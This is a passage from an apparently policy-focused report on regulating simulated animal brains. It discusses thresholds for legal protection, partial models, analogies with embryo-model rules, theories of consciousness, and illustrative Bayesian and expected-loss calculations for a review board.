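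| 1–4 | Replaces abstract units with point neurons and runs them at the timescale of spikes | 2 |
| 5–7 | Separates excitatory from inhibitory cells, bases the wiring on a few observations, extends the circuit to a whole brain area | 2 |
| 8–11 | Uses a partial connectome, adds subclasses of cell, short-term plasticity and dopamine | 3 |
| 12–13 | Extends the model to the whole brain and adds longer-lasting plasticity | 4 |
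| 14 | Replaces the estimated connections with a complete, verified connectome | 5 |
| 15–21 | Adds compartments, more modulators, the rest of the nervous system and finer time steps, among other things | 5 |

In this order, the model becomes a minimal brain emulation at step 14. A team that took only the necessary steps would get there at step 11, and a team that left its wiring one level short until it had added everything else would get there at step 21. So the step at which the model crosses the legal threshold depends partly on the order of work, which has no obvious connection with whether the model could suffer.

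None of the steps looks decisive to the team carrying it out. Even in step 14, the team would replace the estimated connections one region at a time, and replacing the last region might hardly change activity elsewhere. Step 12 is similar, since the model goes from 89% of the neurons to 90% during routine work.

### The argument from small steps

A developer could turn this into an argument against ever needing a licence:

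1. A hundred abstract units with random connections need no protection.
2. If a model needs no protection, the same model with one more step of detail needs none either.
3. Therefore a model that has taken all 21 steps needs no protection.

Philosophers call this kind of argument a sorites, from the Greek word for a heap, because adding one grain never seems to turn a few grains into a heap. It also runs backwards. Someone who is sure that a complete mouse emulation deserves protection can remove one step at a time and conclude that a hundred random units deserve it too, along with nearly every model in neuroscience. Anyone who thinks that the first model needs no protection and the last one does must therefore reject premise 2. (Someone who thinks no program can be sentient doesn't need the argument.)

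Premise 2 is tempting because it is probably true of any given step. Suppose exactly one of the 21 steps makes the difference and nobody has any idea which. Each step then has about a 5% chance (1 in 21) of being that step. A board that concludes "probably not this one" at every review will be right about 20 of the 21 steps but will still let the model through.

There may also be no single decisive step, because small changes can add up. Linssen and Koene compare this to genetics, where hundreds of places in the genome are associated with intelligence test scores and each accounts for a tiny proportion of the result. They expect that details of a brain model could likewise have subtle effects individually and large effects in combination. If so, a board that examines only the latest change would miss the combined effect.

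A threshold can be vague and still have clear cases on both sides. A model of a hundred random units clearly falls short. Anyone who accepts that a program could qualify at all should agree that a simulation of a whole mouse brain does, if it has a verified connectome, full plasticity and a body, and its behaviour and activity fall within the range of real mice. The argument from small steps shows at most that some models between these two are hard to classify. A board can decide those case by case, with a rule about who bears the burden of proof.

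A legislature can draw a sharp line for convenience. A voting age of 18 doesn't imply that people mature overnight. Several countries stop research on human embryos 14 days after fertilisation, and they did not need to agree on what changes that day. Holm (2025), in *Human Stem Cell-Based Embryo Models in Implantation Research*, argues that embryo rules in most jurisdictions are best understood as political compromises that people with opposed moral views could each accept for their own reasons. He adds that when something new appears, officials who want to extend the rule by analogy have no agreed rationale to apply to it.

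A regulator of brain models should therefore record why it put the line where it did. *A two-tier framework for responsible research on human embryo models* (2026) bases its limits on the principle that no embryo model should ever become capable of sentience. It sets a first limit at the equivalent of about day 28 of development and allows work up to day 56 under stricter oversight. It places day 56 well before the earliest point at which anyone seriously debates sentience, which leaves a safety margin. Nobody can measure such a margin on the 21 steps, because researchers disagree about where the doubtful zone begins. The nearest equivalent would be to put the line at the earliest step that a sizeable minority of experts regard as doubtful, and to move it when their views change.

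### Whether a part can matter alone

This report has so far considered the risk of experience only in whole-brain simulations. If part of a brain could have experiences by itself, the complete cortex simulations at the two laboratories would already carry that risk.

In *Are There Islands of Awareness?*, Bayne, Seth and Massimini (2020) define an island of awareness as a conscious stream that receives no sensory input from the body or its surroundings and cannot express itself through movement. They discuss three candidates without claiming that any is conscious. One is the brain of a dead pig, which researchers removed up to four hours after death and supplied with oxygen and nutrients, restoring some functions of its cells for several hours. Another is the cerebral organoid, a small piece of brain-like tissue grown from stem cells. The third is a hemisphere that surgeons have disconnected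 but left in the skull, an operation called hemispherotomy, to treat severe epilepsy in children.

No behavioural test can detect an island of awareness, because the tissue has no muscles to move. Doctors can detect awareness in some patients who cannot move, for example by asking them to imagine something while a scanner records their brain activity, but most of these methods need a working sense through which the patient can receive the request. Similarly, a model of a tenth of a mouse brain has no behaviour to film, and giving it a standard body would not help if the modelled part contains neither sensory nor motor circuits.

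The examiner can still look at activity, and disconnected hemispheres provide the best evidence on what to expect. For *Hemispherotomy leads to persistent sleep-like slow waves in the isolated cortex* (2025), Colombo, Favaro and colleagues recorded scalp EEG from ten awake children before surgery and between about six months and three years after it. The surgery disconnected a whole hemisphere in seven children and a large part of one in the other three. Afterwards, the disconnected cortex produced the slow waves of deep sleep, while the other hemisphere showed activity typical of wakefulness. The team provisionally concluded that awareness in the isolated cortex is absent or reduced.

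It is still an open question whether an isolated hemisphere is aware. People woken from deep sleep sometimes report dreams. A brain-scanning study, *Default-mode network activity is retained in the isolated hemisphere*, found continued activity in a network that healthy people use when they daydream. Responding to earlier findings of this kind, Colombo and colleagues argue that such networks also persist under general anaesthesia, so they are weak evidence of awareness.

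Isolated tissue also behaves differently from the same tissue in an intact brain, and the difference depends on the tissue's size. Bayne and colleagues describe slabs of cortex cut off from the rest of the brain. A slab of 10 by 6 millimetres produced a burst of activity only every 10 to 30 seconds, while one of 30 by 20 millimetres produced a slow rhythm of about one wave per second. An examiner who simulated a tenth of a mouse brain alone and compared it with the same tenth inside a living mouse would find a mismatch even if the model were perfect. The examiner should either give the simulated part recordings of the input it normally receives or compare it with isolated tissue.

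The choice of input may affect whether a partial model could be conscious, as well as how it performs on the test. Modellers often give an isolated region random background signals to stand in for the parts they have left out. Bayne and colleagues suggest that replacing the missing input to isolated cortex, for instance by electrical stimulation, might restore some form of consciousness. Whether this could work in a model depends on what the deeper regions of the brain do. If they only keep the cortex active, a program could supply substitute signals and a cortex-only model might be conscious. If they help produce experience, no cortex-only model could be conscious, however detailed.

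The part's origin is also relevant. *Precautionary Principle and Post-Mortem Brain Resuscitation* argues that a brain that developed normally is more likely to be conscious than an organoid that never received the input that shapes a brain. By the same reasoning, a region copied from an adult mouse's connectome deserves more caution than one wired from statistical rules, because the copy preserves the effects of the mouse's life.

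Some measures of consciousness do not rely on behaviour. In one, researchers stimulate the cortex with a magnetic pulse and calculate how complex the brain's response is. This measure has detected consciousness in people who were dreaming or under the anaesthetic ketamine, and an examiner could easily do something similar to a model. But Cecconi, Laureys and Annen point out in *Islands of Awareness or Cortical Complexity?* that researchers validated such measures in humans and animals against ordinary signs of consciousness. An island of awareness shows none of those signs, so nobody can check the measure in the case where it is most needed.

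Part of a brain might matter on its own, which is a good reason not to rely on the share of neurons simulated. A rule could also list combinations of regions that prompt a review whatever fraction of the brain they make up. Obvious entries would be a whole mammalian cortex with substitute input and any set of regions that includes the main circuits for pain.

### What happened with embryo models

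Stem-cell researchers have already had to regulate something built up from parts. They can make human stem cells organise themselves into structures that resemble early embryos, and newer versions reproduce more of the embryo. The International Society for Stem Cell Research (ISSCR) distinguished two kinds of model in its 2021 guidelines on which experiments need review. "Integrated" models contain both the cells that form the body and all the supporting tissues, such as the future placenta, and needed approval from a specialised committee. "Non-integrated" models lack some of these cells or tissues, and researchers only had to report them.

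The 2021 guidelines' distinction between integrated and non-integrated models soon stopped working. *Stem cell-based embryo models* (Clark, Cook-Andersen and colleagues, 2025), the report of an ISSCR working group, explains that several teams had since made complex models that skip an early stage of development. Some formed organised embryo-like structures without the cells that make the placenta, so they would have counted as non-integrated and escaped full review. The working group recommended reviewing every human model with an organised three-dimensional structure, whichever tissues it lacks.

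| Model | 2021 guidelines | 2025 recommendation |
|---|---|---|
| Placental or yolk-sac tissue grown alone | Exempt | Exempt |
| Flat, patterned colonies of stem cells | Report only | Exempt |
| Gastruloids, which imitate some aspects of embryo formation | Report only | Full review |
| Blastoids, which imitate an embryo about to implant | Full review | Full review |

The ISSCR put the change into its 2025 guidelines. Rules for brain models could run into the same problem if they base exemptions on one missing part. If a rule exempted every model without a body, or every model without a measured connectome, developers might achieve the same organisation another way, and the exemption would then cover models it was not meant to cover. The table also shows that a revision can loosen the rules for simple work while tightening them for complex work.

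A different proposal, published in 2023 by the developmental biologist Nicolas Rivron and colleagues, is based on what a model could become. According to *With in vitro model advances, group proposes refined legal definition* (2023), a press release from the journal's publisher, they would legally define an embryo as a group of human cells that, together with elements that perform the functions of the placenta and uterus, has the potential to form a fetus. Current embryo models do not meet this definition. To tell when one does, Rivron and colleagues look for "tipping points", using evidence that the model develops in the laboratory as an embryo does and that similar models made from animal cells can grow into live, fertile animals.

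Holm's objections have counterparts for brains. First, by the time researchers see a model develop exactly like an embryo, they have already made what the rule was meant to prevent. A regulator who waits to see whether ten parts work together as a mouse brain would likewise find out only once a simulated mouse brain was running. Second, the animal evidence helps only if animal models always reach the tipping point before human ones, and Holm sees no reason to expect this. Success or failure in joining fly parts would be an equally poor guide to whether mouse parts can be joined.

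Third, he finds the idea of "a model" too vague. One can swap bricks in a LEGO Ferrari for a while before it stops being a model of that car, and nobody can say in advance which swap will make the difference. A brain model that changes weekly has the same problem. A regulator can partly avoid it by placing duties on the operator and the project instead of on a particular version.

Holm distinguishes the potential of an embryo, which develops through its own powers, from the mere possibility that somebody could turn one thing into another. The analogy is limited because a stored model of a tenth of a mouse brain does not develop the rest by itself. The fact that it could readily be completed gives it no moral claim of its own, but may give a regulator a practical reason to act early, because the last stage could be too quick for anyone to review.

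### Four rules for partial models

The embryo debate and the two worked examples suggest four rules. Each would work on some routes and fail on others.

| Rule | Ten laboratories | One laboratory, 21 steps | Ordinary research it might capture |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add up parts across projects | Review when the parts total 90% | No effect until the project itself reaches the line | Every published model of a mouse circuit |
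| Review at fixed increments | No effect until someone joins the parts | Review every few steps | Routine upgrades |
| Review when parts are joined or a loop is closed | Review before the first connection | Little effect until the team adds a body | Models of two linked regions |
| Judge parts by how easily someone could complete them | Review once the parts and the shared format exist | Review once the missing data exist | Anything based on a public connectome |

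**Adding up parts across projects.** The regulator keeps a running total of the neurons that all registered models of a species cover, counting overlapping regions once. This is the only rule in the table that ignores who owns the parts, so it works well against developers who split a model among several owners. But if 180 unrelated groups each published a model of a different half per cent of the mouse brain, the total would reach 90%, even if the models used incompatible software and nobody planned to combine them. The last group to publish would bear the regulatory burden of everyone else's work. The total makes sense only for projects that are under common control or have adopted the same format for exchanging signals.

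A brain model could be reviewed at fixed increments as it is built up. Clark and colleagues recommend something close to this for embryo models. Under their recommendations, researchers explain why a simpler model would not do, set a time limit for the experiment, report regularly, and may ask for an extension only if the committee is up to date on the work. For a brain model, the increment could be three steps on the survey's scales, giving seven reviews, or a tenfold rise in neurons, giving about five reviews between a circuit of a thousand neurons and a whole mouse brain.

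The main weakness of this rule is that it can lead a board to act on the argument from small steps. At each review, the board sees a modest change to a model it has already approved, and the team has spent more money since the last meeting. To prevent this, the board should judge the whole model afresh every time, comparing it with living animals and with the first version it saw, not only with the previous one. The rule also doesn't address the ten laboratories, because none of their models needs to grow.

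One approach is to review a simulation when its parts are joined or a loop is closed. The closest precedent concerns embryo models and comes from Lewis and Holm (2026), in *Human stem cell-based embryo models and the 2025 ISSCR Guidelines*. Committees review one protocol at a time, so a programme could develop placental, uterine and embryo-like tissue under separate exempt protocols and meet the specialised committee late. Lewis and Holm propose a "consultation trigger", under which researchers would notify the committee when a protocol includes planned steps that should make a later model markedly more integrated, such as adding placenta-like tissue to an embryo model. The committee would then decide whether a full review was necessary. Work on placental tissue alone would stay exempt, even if the tissue might later be used in an embryo model.

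If this rule were applied to brains, the laboratories could build their tenths of a brain freely, but anyone who planned to connect two of them would have to file a notice first. Closing a loop, so that a model's output changes its own later input, would also count as joining, whether the signals pass through a body or another brain region. But neuroscientists join regions all the time. A model of the thalamus and cortex already has two parts in a loop, and a rule that covered it would cover much of the field. Setting a minimum size would mostly solve this problem. If the rule applied only to joined models with at least a million mammalian neurons, it would exclude small circuits but still cover any two of the ten tenths.

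Lewis and Holm's trigger also depends on what researchers intend or can reasonably expect, which is hard to prove. In the ten-laboratory case, the shared format is useful evidence of intent, since people rarely agree on a format for exchanging signals between models they mean to keep separate.

**Judging parts by how easily someone could complete them.** This applies Rivron's idea to brains. A regulator could compare the time a competent team would need to finish the model with the time a review takes. If the ten parts would take a week to connect and a review takes 45 days, the regulator has to act before anyone starts connecting them. By contrast, a team with 90% of a mouse's neurons and guessed wiring would still need years to make the connectome.

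But the estimates would be guesses, and they would change for reasons outside a laboratory's control. A group that published a modest model of the hippocampus in 2027 could come under review in 2030 because other groups had released models of the rest of the brain. Anyone can already download the fly connectome and a working model, so by this test every fly laboratory holds an almost complete brain. The rule would be tolerable only if it led to light duties, such as an entry in a register or conditions on releasing the last few parts, and did not by itself stop anyone's work.

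A regulator would do best to require a review mainly when parts are joined, subject to a minimum size, and to review single projects above that size each time they grow by a set increment. It could add up separate parts only within a group that shares control or a signal format. The notice it needs before a release would depend on how easily the model could be completed. Under these rules, the ten laboratories would register their shared format and continue working, and the first to connect two parts would need a review. The laboratory building its model in 21 steps would go before the board every few steps once the model passed a million neurons.

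To deal with deliberate splitting, the rules also need to treat everyone working to a common plan as one operator. Shared funding, staff who move between the companies, and a signal format that only those companies use would all count as evidence of a plan. A developer who split a model to avoid a licence would then face the penalties for concealment. The provision would not apply to ten independent laboratories that published compatible parts in good faith, nor should it. In that case, regulators would need to find whoever downloads the parts and connects them, who may be someone they have never heard of.

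## What a crossed threshold shows about sentience, and how a board decides under doubt

Suppose somebody connects the ten laboratories' parts into one simulated mouse brain, and it passes every test the examiner runs. The board then knows that the program closely matches a mouse, but not whether it feels anything, because the examiner measured only wiring, movement and firing. The board should therefore record one finding on fidelity, stating how closely the model matches the animal and how confident the board is of that, and a separate finding on what such a match implies about sentience.

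Neuroscientists can check the finding on fidelity and overturn it with better recordings, but the finding on sentience depends on disputes about consciousness that no test of a single model will resolve. If the board combined the two findings in one verdict, a developer could attack a sound measurement by citing a philosopher who thinks that programs cannot feel, and a campaigner could present a match in firing rates as official proof that the program was in pain.

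### From a close match to a feeling animal

The argument that links fidelity to sentience has three premises:

1. Mice are sentient.
2. Their sentience depends on the causal organisation of their brains (which parts affect which others, and how), whatever the parts are made of.
3. The model copies that organisation closely enough.
4. Therefore the model is sentient.

Few scientists would dispute that mice are sentient. The *New York Declaration on Animal Consciousness* (2024) describes strong scientific support for conscious experience in mammals and birds, but only "at least a realistic possibility" of it in insects. The case for protecting a simulated fly is therefore weaker than the case for protecting a simulated mouse, before anyone examines either program.

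An examiner can confirm that a model has the verified connectome and point neurons the rule requires, but the model may still not be a close enough copy, because the rule may omit a detail that experience needs. Chomanski reports an objection of this kind from the philosopher Eric Mandelbaum. Consciousness might arise from the way neurons convert information between electrical and chemical formats, in which case a model would have to copy processes inside the cell.

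A model could also get most of its neuron count from a region that seems to contribute little to experience. The cerebellum holds more than half of a mouse's neurons, yet people born without one are conscious.

Putting rough numbers on the premises shows how much the tests can achieve. Imagine a board whose members are 99% sure that mice are sentient, think it 40% likely that causal organisation is enough, and think it 50% likely that the threshold demands the right level of detail. For a model that has certainly crossed the threshold, the chance of sentience is then

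$$0.99 \times 0.4 \times 0.5 \approx 0.20$$

If the same members were 30% sure that flies are sentient, their figure for a fly would be 6%. Nobody can measure these probabilities, and another board would choose others. Whatever numbers a board chooses, a better test of the match cannot remove its doubt about consciousness in general, and so cannot raise this board's figure for the mouse above 20%.

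### Assuming the most

In *Ethics of brain emulations*, Sandberg (2014) proposed a rule for acting while these doubts remain, which he called the principle of assuming the most. As BioEdge's *Great suffering software!* quotes him, people should assume that an emulation "could have the same mental properties as the original system" and treat it accordingly. In Ars Technica's *If software looks like a brain and acts like a brain*, he described what might count as evidence against the assumption. If the program's internal electrical activity looked nothing like the real animal's, he would conclude that the simulation was not close.

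The principle covers only systems that emulate an animal, so it depends on the finding about fidelity. It also offers less protection than its name suggests, because "accordingly" means only as well as people treat the animal. Ars Technica points out that even strict laboratory standards place few restrictions on work with invertebrates, so a perfect fly emulation would gain almost no protection. Chomanski notes that the US Animal Welfare Act excludes the rats and mice that laboratories use most. A board that applied the principle literally under that Act would leave a simulated mouse without the Act's protection.

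A faulty copy might also suffer more than the animal does. The philosopher Thomas Metzinger, quoted in Gizmodo's *Would it be evil to build a functional brain inside a computer?*, expects the first conscious machines to have all kinds of functional deficits and to experience them. He compares building such machines to engineering infants with cognitive deficits for research. Bradley and Saad (2025), in *AI Alignment Versus AI Ethical Treatment*, imagine a human emulation called Emma, assembled by a company from thousands of brain scans. Before Emma can think coherently, she goes through several million simulated years of badly disordered processing, then about another million in states resembling dreams or psychosis.

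Failing a fidelity test therefore does not prove that a model is well. Sandberg thought that a simulation in the equivalent of an epileptic seizure was probably not conscious, but he found that case closer to something worrying. If a model has a mouse's wiring but disordered activity, a board can record that it does not match the animal, but should not treat it as harmless for that reason.

Sandberg has a separate argument that holds even if the program feels nothing. In a passage in Live Science's *Uploading the Mind*, he writes that "the same cruel impulse is present" in pinching the tail of a simulated mouse as in pinching a living one. Because this argument concerns the character of the person doing the pinching, it gives a board a reason to forbid pointless cruelty to any lifelike simulation, but not to halt careful research.

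### Theories on which a perfect copy feels nothing

Integrated information theory, developed by the neuroscientist Giulio Tononi, ties consciousness to physical cause and effect. It holds that a system is conscious to the degree that its parts, as a whole, constrain one another's past and future states more than they would if the system were divided. The calculation applies to the hardware, so the program it runs matters only through its effect on the physical circuits.

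In *Dissociating Artificial Intelligence from Artificial Consciousness*, Findlay, Marshall and colleagues (2024) applied the theory to a small network of on-off units and to a basic computer, built from similar units, that simulates the network exactly. The network formed one integrated whole, while the computer broke up into small fragments with nothing like the network's structure. This result did not depend on what the computer was simulating. They conclude that a digital computer could reproduce a person's behaviour, and possibly simulate the neurons in their brain, without having their experience.

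If integrated information theory is right, a verified mouse emulation on graphics processors does not feel what a mouse feels, and a regulator concerned with suffering should inspect chips instead of software. The same model might be conscious on a chip whose physical circuits influence one another as neurons do. But the theory is unusually contentious. More than a hundred researchers signed a 2023 open letter calling it pseudoscience. Critics also object that it attributes consciousness to some simple grids of logic gates, an implication Tononi accepts.

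Anil Seth, one of the three researchers who described islands of awareness, has a different reason for doubt. In *Conscious Artificial Intelligence and Biological Naturalism*, he argues that consciousness depends on our nature as living organisms, which have to keep themselves alive. A program can calculate a mouse's metabolism, but nothing in the computer dies if the calculation goes wrong. He thinks artificial consciousness is unlikely on current trajectories but more plausible as systems become more like brains or living things. An accurate mouse emulation would be about as brain-like as software can be, so his view is a reason to lower the 40%, but not to zero.

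Functionalists, who hold that mental states depend on what the parts of a system do, usually reply with a thought experiment. In the version in Reducing Suffering's *Which Computations Do I Care About*, scientists replace a person's neurons one at a time with silicon chips that respond exactly as the neurons did. The person thinks and behaves the same throughout and, on waking, could not tell whether they had neurons or chips. If experience had faded along the way, the person would still sincerely describe having it, which functionalists find very hard to believe.

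The thought experiment assumes that the chips copy everything important about a neuron, which Seth would deny is possible. It also ends with billions of physical chips connected like neurons, which a supporter of integrated information theory might well accept as conscious. The functionalist must still extend the argument to a program whose simulated neurons take turns on shared processors, a step Findlay and colleagues reject.

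Functionalists also disagree about what a simulation has to match. Some think it is enough to produce the right output for every input, so a program that behaved exactly like a rat would have a rat's mind, however it worked internally. Most think the internal organisation matters too, and a regulator who checks brain activity as well as behaviour is following their view.

### Birch's categories and the gaming problem

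Jonathan Birch wrote *The Edge of Sentience* for officials who have to act while these disputes continue. In *Précis of The Edge of Sentience*, Birch (2025) suggests replacing "Is it sentient?" with "Is it a sentience candidate, an investigation priority, or neither?" In the book, a system is a sentience candidate if the evidence implies a realistic possibility of sentience that it would be irresponsible to ignore, and is rich enough for people to identify welfare risks and design precautions. An investigation priority falls short of this, but further research could plausibly change the verdict and there is a pressing reason to do it.

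A verified mouse emulation meets the second condition unusually well, because researchers already know what hurts a mouse and which drugs relieve its pain, and much of that knowledge would carry over to a faithful copy. Eon's fly is better described as an investigation priority. Its structure falls just short of the minimum for an emulation, nobody has run it independently, and the sentience of insects is uncertain.

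Birch thinks that sentience candidates deserve precautions in proportion to the risk. He would have panels of ordinary citizens judge what is proportionate, since scientific expertise does not settle how much of a burden a society should bear. For artificial systems, he adds a run-ahead principle, under which regulation should always be stricter than the risks from current technology alone would justify, to allow for credible future developments. On that principle, a regulator should have its rules for mouse emulations ready while the largest accurate brain map still covers only a cubic millimetre.

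In *Worry About Sentient AI—Not for the Reasons You Think*, an interview with Strickland, Birch imagined OpenWorm, a project to emulate a roundworm's nervous system, leading to an "OpenMouse". He would take the possibility that an OpenMouse is sentient seriously, because it would re-create the computations of a brain that achieves sentience in the living animal. He does not consider large language models sentience candidates on present evidence, however human they sound. When an animal behaves as if it feels something, the best explanation is usually that it does. But a language model has learned from a vast body of human writing, which probably includes everything needed to persuade people that it feels. Birch calls this the gaming problem.

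The gaming problem affects some brain models much more than others. Suppose the board had given a 10% chance that a simulated mouse's pain circuits work as a real mouse's do, and the simulated mouse then licks an injured paw and stops when the examiner applies a simulated painkiller.

| How the team built the model | Chance of this behaviour if the circuits work | Chance if they don't | Board's new estimate that they work |
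|---|---|---|---|
| From measured wiring, without using any pain behaviour | 80% | 10% | 47% |
| By training on film of injured mice | 95% | 90% | 10.5% |

A behaviour such as licking is strong evidence of pain in a model built from wiring, because nobody programmed it in. It is almost worthless as evidence in a trained model, because training would produce it whether or not the model felt pain. Many large models mix measured wiring with fitted values, so the examiner should check whether the fitting would have rewarded each sign of pain. A developer who wants a low score can also train a sign away, so the absence of licking in a heavily fitted model is equally weak evidence.

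Even in the model built from wiring, the licking is evidence only that the copy is close to the original. A perfect copy that felt nothing would lick its paw too, so the behaviour cannot help the board choose between Seth's view and the functionalists' view.

For systems that can game behavioural tests, Birch recommends looking for computational features that theories link to consciousness. He and 18 other researchers proposed this method in a 2023 report on AI. One theory they used, global workspace theory, holds that content becomes conscious when it wins a competition between brain areas and the brain broadcasts it widely. An examiner could look for such a workspace in a simulation trained to imitate behaviour. The search would add little for an accurate emulation, since the copy would have a workspace if the mouse does.

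### What a positive or negative result is worth

The board also has to decide how far to trust the finding on fidelity. If a share $p$ of the models it receives have truly crossed the threshold, and its tests catch a share $s$ of those and wrongly flag a share $f$ of the others, then the chance that a flagged model has crossed is

$$P(\text{crossed} \mid \text{positive}) = \frac{ps}{ps + (1-p)f}$$

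If 50 of 1,000 submitted models have crossed the threshold, and the tests catch 90% of those and wrongly flag 10% of the rest, the board flags 45 models that have crossed and 95 that have not. A flagged model therefore has about a 32% chance of having crossed. The board clears the other 860 models, five of which have crossed, so a cleared model still has about a 0.6% chance of having crossed.

| Share that truly crossed | Tests catch | Tests wrongly flag | Chance of a crossing after a positive | After a negative |
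|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 90% | 10% | 8% | 0.1% |
| 5% | 90% | 10% | 32% | 0.6% |
| 20% | 90% | 10% | 69% | 2.7% |
| 5% | 90% | 2% | 70% | 0.5% |
| 5% | 60% | 10% | 24% | 2.3% |

A model that tests positive has an 8% chance of having truly crossed the threshold in one pool of models and a 69% chance in another, because the share of models that have crossed differs between the pools. A board should therefore estimate that share before it sees any test results, based on how teams built the models. A project with a complete mouse connectome belongs in a different pool from a project with statistical wiring. Reducing false positives makes a positive result much more informative and hardly changes a negative one, while missing more true crossings mostly makes a negative result less informative.

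Poor reference data mainly make negative results less reliable. The board requires positive evidence of a match, so when recordings from living animals are too sparse or noisy, even a perfect model fails to show one. Suppose the recordings are this poor for half the submitted models, and the board records all of those as negative. The tests now catch 45% of true crossings and wrongly flag 5% of models that have not crossed. The chance of a crossing after a positive result is still 32%, because both rates have halved, but the chance after a negative result rises from 0.6% to 3%.

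The board can avoid this loss by recording "undecided" as a separate result. Models that fail against good recordings then stay at 0.6%, and models that nobody could properly test remain at their starting 5%. Funders could also use this record to see which recordings to pay for next.

After a positive result, a second test with the same error rates raises the chance that the simulation has crossed the threshold from 32% to 81% if it is also positive, and returns it to 5% if it is negative. These figures hold only if the two tests' errors are independent. A second test that uses the same reference mice may repeat the first test's error.

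### Choosing a response

The right response depends on what each mistake costs. Let $H$ be the expected harm of letting a crossed model run as planned, $C$ the cost of a response to the research, and $r$ the share of the harm that the response prevents. The expected loss is

$$L = C + (1-r)\,pH$$

where $p$ is now the chance that this particular model has crossed. As an illustration, set $H$ at 100 for a mouse, a figure that already allows for the chance that a faithful copy feels nothing. Let a ban on painful stimuli cost 1 and prevent half the harm, a pause for further tests cost 10 and prevent 80%, and a halt cost 25 and prevent all of it.

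| Chance of a crossing | No action | Ban painful stimuli | Pause for tests | Halt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6% (a negative) | 0.6 | 1.3 | 10.1 | 25 |
| 3% (a negative, with poor data) | 3.0 | 2.5 | 10.6 | 25 |
| 32% (one positive) | 32.1 | 17.1 | 16.4 | 25 |
| 81% (two positives) | 81.0 | 41.5 | 26.2 | 25 |

The response with the lowest expected loss changes in every row. With these losses, a ban on painful stimuli becomes worthwhile above 2%, a pause above 30% and a halt above 75%. After one positive result, a pause is only slightly better than a ban, so a board could reasonably choose either.

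The imaginary board put a fly's chance of sentience at under a third of a mouse's, so $H$ would be about 30 for a fly. The ban would be worthwhile above roughly 7%, and a pause would never be worthwhile. But if the operator planned to run ten times as many copies, $H$ would be 300 and a single positive result would justify a halt, though capping the number of copies would usually be better for everyone.

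A sceptic who puts the chance that organisation is enough at 4% instead of 40% would use 10 for the mouse, and after one positive result would still prefer the inexpensive ban (a loss of 2.6) to doing nothing (a loss of 3.2). This supports the advice in *The Interests of Digital Minds* to look for easy and inexpensive precautions when nobody is sure whether a digital mind is there.

Further tests do not protect the simulation while it keeps running, so they should be combined with one of the other measures. To limit stimuli, Sandberg suggested virtual painkillers, which would work better than real ones because the operator can leave out the signals that correspond to pain. But the operator has to know which signals those are, and recordings are scarcest in the deep regions that process pain. Virtual painkillers would also defeat the purpose of a study of pain, and they would not relieve other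 kinds of distress, such as that caused by monotonous surroundings, which Sandberg also mentions.

Pausing a simulation is gentler than interrupting an experiment on a living mouse. The operator can save the program's state and later restart it from the same moment. Even on theories in which programs can feel, a stopped program presumably feels nothing. The pause mostly burdens the researchers, so the board's order to pause should expire on a fixed date unless the board renews it.

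A board can halt a simulation without deleting anything by requiring the operator to store the model. *Can software suffer?* (2014), the publisher's summary of Sandberg's paper, lists among the open questions what happens if someone "kills" one version of an emulation and leaves others running. Storing the model postpones that question and preserves the evidence in case the finding on fidelity later turns out to be wrong.

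### Who has to prove what

One argument for putting the burden on developers is that a mistake about a system that feels may be terrible, while precautions are often easy to take. *The Interests of Digital Minds* compares ignoring the doubt to fumigating a building after hearing a sound from inside that could be a knock or just the wind. Niikawa, Hayashi and colleagues (2022) discuss a precautionary principle under which people should treat a brain organoid as conscious if they are uncertain whether it is and could harm it by assuming that it isn't. Researchers can then turn to the more tractable question of what kinds of experience it could have. For a simulated mouse brain, that question leads to a list of stimuli to avoid.

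Bradley and Saad go further, arguing for a strong presumption against creating emulations that merit moral consideration and aligning them with human values, and for delay until people resolve the ethical problems. Much of their case concerns human-like minds that a company would deceive, reset and reshape to make them safe and useful, so it applies only partly to mice. Their point about timing still applies fully. Useful emulations are not imminent, so nobody yet profits from discounting their interests, which makes it easier to think about them fairly now than later.

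Putting the burden of proof on the developer is difficult because nobody can prove that a program feels nothing. A developer could cite integrated information theory, but that would excuse every model on ordinary computers or none, depending on whether the board accepted the theory. A law that required such proof in each case would amount to a ban, including on work that might replace experiments on living animals. In the short run, that work would spare fewer animals than it might seem, because making the simulations accurate will probably require animal experiments, as Sandberg pointed out in the talk that Gizmodo reported.

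A fairer arrangement divides the burden among the legislature, the developer and the regulator. The legislature decides which species count and whether to treat causal organisation as enough, since the answers are the same for every project, and it reviews them as the science changes. The developer has to supply the evidence on fidelity, which it holds and can produce. The regulator has to justify its response, with stronger evidence for a halt than for a ban on painful stimuli. Under the illustrative costs, it would need to show a 2% chance that the threshold has been crossed for the ban and a 75% chance for the halt. If nobody has the necessary recordings, the estimated chance that the model has crossed stays at its starting value, so neither side benefits from the missing evidence.

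If politicians choose the species list, they may leave out animals that should be protected, as the exclusion of laboratory mice from the Animal Welfare Act shows. Chomanski also finds little solid evidence that research review boards protect their subjects well. Since a simulated animal cannot complain, he suggests letting other people sue on its behalf and keep part of any damages. He concedes that this would give plaintiffs a financial interest in abuse, but thinks liability insurers could help to limit the problem. A less adversarial option is to have one board member argue for the simulation. This would address Metzinger's complaint that conscious machines would have no representative on any ethics committee. That member should be able to appeal against a clearance, just as the developer can appeal against a halt.
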